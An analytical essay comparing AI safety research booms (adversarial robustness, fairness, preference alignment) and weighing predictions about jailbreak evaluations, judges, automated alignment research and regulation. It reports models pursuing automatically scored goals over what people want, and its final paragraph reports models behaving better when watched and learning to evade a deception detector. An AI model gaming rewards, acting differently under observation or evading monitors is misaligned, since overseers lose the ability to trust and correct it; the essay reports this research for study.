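The audit probably makes judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. It left out answers that the first judge had marked as safe, including plain refusals that almost any judge would get right. For the same reason, it couldn't show how many harmful answers that judge had missed. But the labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work, so the share of dangerous answers may be below 22%.

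Earlier re-tests had mostly exposed weak defences, but this one reduced the apparent success of attacks. Errors can also make attacks look weaker than they are. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a shared set of testing tools, reports that fixing software bugs alone raised an attack's success rate by up to 28%, and that few researchers had adopted earlier shared tools.

AISI's 40-fold improvement is the exception. Government testers measured it themselves, with experts who were trying to break the models. The prediction therefore applies better to small gains in academic papers than to the results of a company's sustained effort.

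**The word and the motive.** *AlignTune* (Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) presents a software toolkit for what it calls post-training alignment. It lists the main obstacles to alignment research as interference between software packages, scattered reward functions and results that others can't reproduce. The paper treats alignment as a stage in making a product, much like testing or packaging. Similarly, many of the safety abstracts in Silva and Oduro's count mentioned no harm.

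However, "outlives" may be the wrong word. When engineers adopt the term without ever having shared the concern, that doesn't show that anyone has lost it. The people who brought preference learning into safety research, such as Leike and Christiano, still work on severe risks.

Robustness researchers now hold safety posts at several companies, and AISI and FAR.AI both rely on testers who adapt their attacks to the system they are testing. Researchers now also audit language models using the methods of fairness research. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), for example, audits how aligned models allocate resources.

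Some solutions have also carried over. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds fairness constraints into the reward model used in RLHF and proves that the resulting fairness passes to the language model trained with it. This applies the fairness boom's method directly to preference alignment, though the proof isn't evidence that any company uses it.

Adversarial training may be a more important example. Rando and colleagues list training against known attacks among the current defences for language models, but note that it offers no guarantee against new ones. Pelrine reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resists jailbreaks well even without external filters, so developers can evidently train some resistance into a model. If OpenAI did this partly by training on attacks, the adversarial-examples boom produced a working solution after all.

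**Easier objectives.** Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on goals that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a test, rather than on people's choices. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT told the Seoul meeting that reinforcement learning had become standard after initial training, and that models pursue automatically scored goals at the expense of what people want. It isn't clear how many preference researchers changed topic as a result, and a company can use both kinds of training on the same model.

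Safety researchers feel a similar pull. FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes the field as moving towards "concrete, tractable problems", which is roughly what Schwinn and colleagues had asked for. Anthropic has gone further and built automated researchers that try to correct one alignment failure at a time. The company considers this comparatively safe for failures with an objective benchmark, because the benchmark shows whether a fix works. It sees more risk in tasks that people find hard to supervise, where an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed.

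Anthropic gives HarmBench as an example of such a benchmark for jailbreaks. Schwinn's group took its harmful requests from HarmBench, and HarmBench's own judge was one of the four that did little better than chance. The audit shows that a benchmark can be easy to score without being objective, but it used older models and a deliberately difficult sample, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's results are wrong. If automated researchers make scored problems much easier to work on, progress on unscored ones could also fall further behind.

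### What a few cases can support

Two earlier booms are a small basis for predicting a third. A pattern that occurs in half of all research fields would appear in both booms one time in four by luck, so someone who considered twenty such patterns would expect about five to fit both. Nobody chose these five predictions before looking at the history, so some could easily be coincidences.

The way the cases were selected also biases the comparison towards failure. A field that solves its problem in a few dozen papers never becomes a boom. The original form of unlearning, which has exact solutions, is one example. Biggio described another in his 2025 lecture, a filter for malicious database commands whose robustness rose from 40% to more than 90% when his colleagues trained it to withstand disguised attacks. He thinks robust models can help when inputs are simple and attackers have few options.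 A proper comparison would include many cases like these, along with fields outside safety. Papers keep coming in most of machine learning, so we can learn little about safety booms in particular from their continued growth.

The three booms also differ in ways that could change the outcome, including how commercially useful their methods were. Robust classifiers and fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy, and companies had little reason to adopt them. According to the blogger Luca Vaudano's notes on another of Carlini's lectures, Carlini said that GPT-4 would be identical if the field of adversarial machine learning had never existed. Preference training, by contrast, made chatbots pleasant enough to sell.

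Given this difference, the prediction that solutions rarely carry over doesn't hold, because companies adopt profitable solutions. The prediction about re-tests still holds, since a company that sells chatbots has an extra reason to publish flattering scores. So does the prediction about vocabulary, because "aligned" now partly describes a good product. The effect on researchers is harder to guess. Commercial demand could keep them working on preferences or draw them to whichever objective improves the next model fastest.

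Legal pressure was strongest in the fairness boom. Employers and lenders faced laws against discrimination long before they used machine learning to make decisions, and lawmakers have since added rules for AI. *It's complicated* (2025) examines how fairness metrics relate to the non-discrimination provisions for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. A company under such rules needs people who can test its systems even after academics lose interest. That need strengthens the prediction that evaluation habits last and weakens the prediction that researchers leave.

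Preference alignment began with much less legal backing, but that is changing. Casper told the Seoul meeting that the EU's AI Office can compel companies to act and fine them, while Britain's institute tests models by invitation. Laws may also define "safety" without regard to anyone's motive. South Korea's AI safety institute works under a law that defines safety to include public trust as well as protection from risks, which covers far more than severe harm.

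The largest difference is how easily outsiders can check a result. One altered image can refute a claim about a classifier, but checking the judges took thousands of human labels. The prediction that gains shrink probably still holds, but researchers will confirm it more slowly and less often, as Schwinn and colleagues expected. A lack of failed re-tests would therefore be weak evidence that the claims are sound.

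Language models may also behave differently when they detect a test, a problem that image classifiers never posed. Lu Wang of the University of Michigan told the Seoul meeting that models followed a developer's instructions more often when there were signs that someone was watching, and that the gap widened as the stated chance of being watched rose. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI described experiments that penalised a model during training whenever a detector found signs of deception in its internal activity. Increasing the penalty mostly taught the model to evade the detector, although at some settings the model produced honest work.
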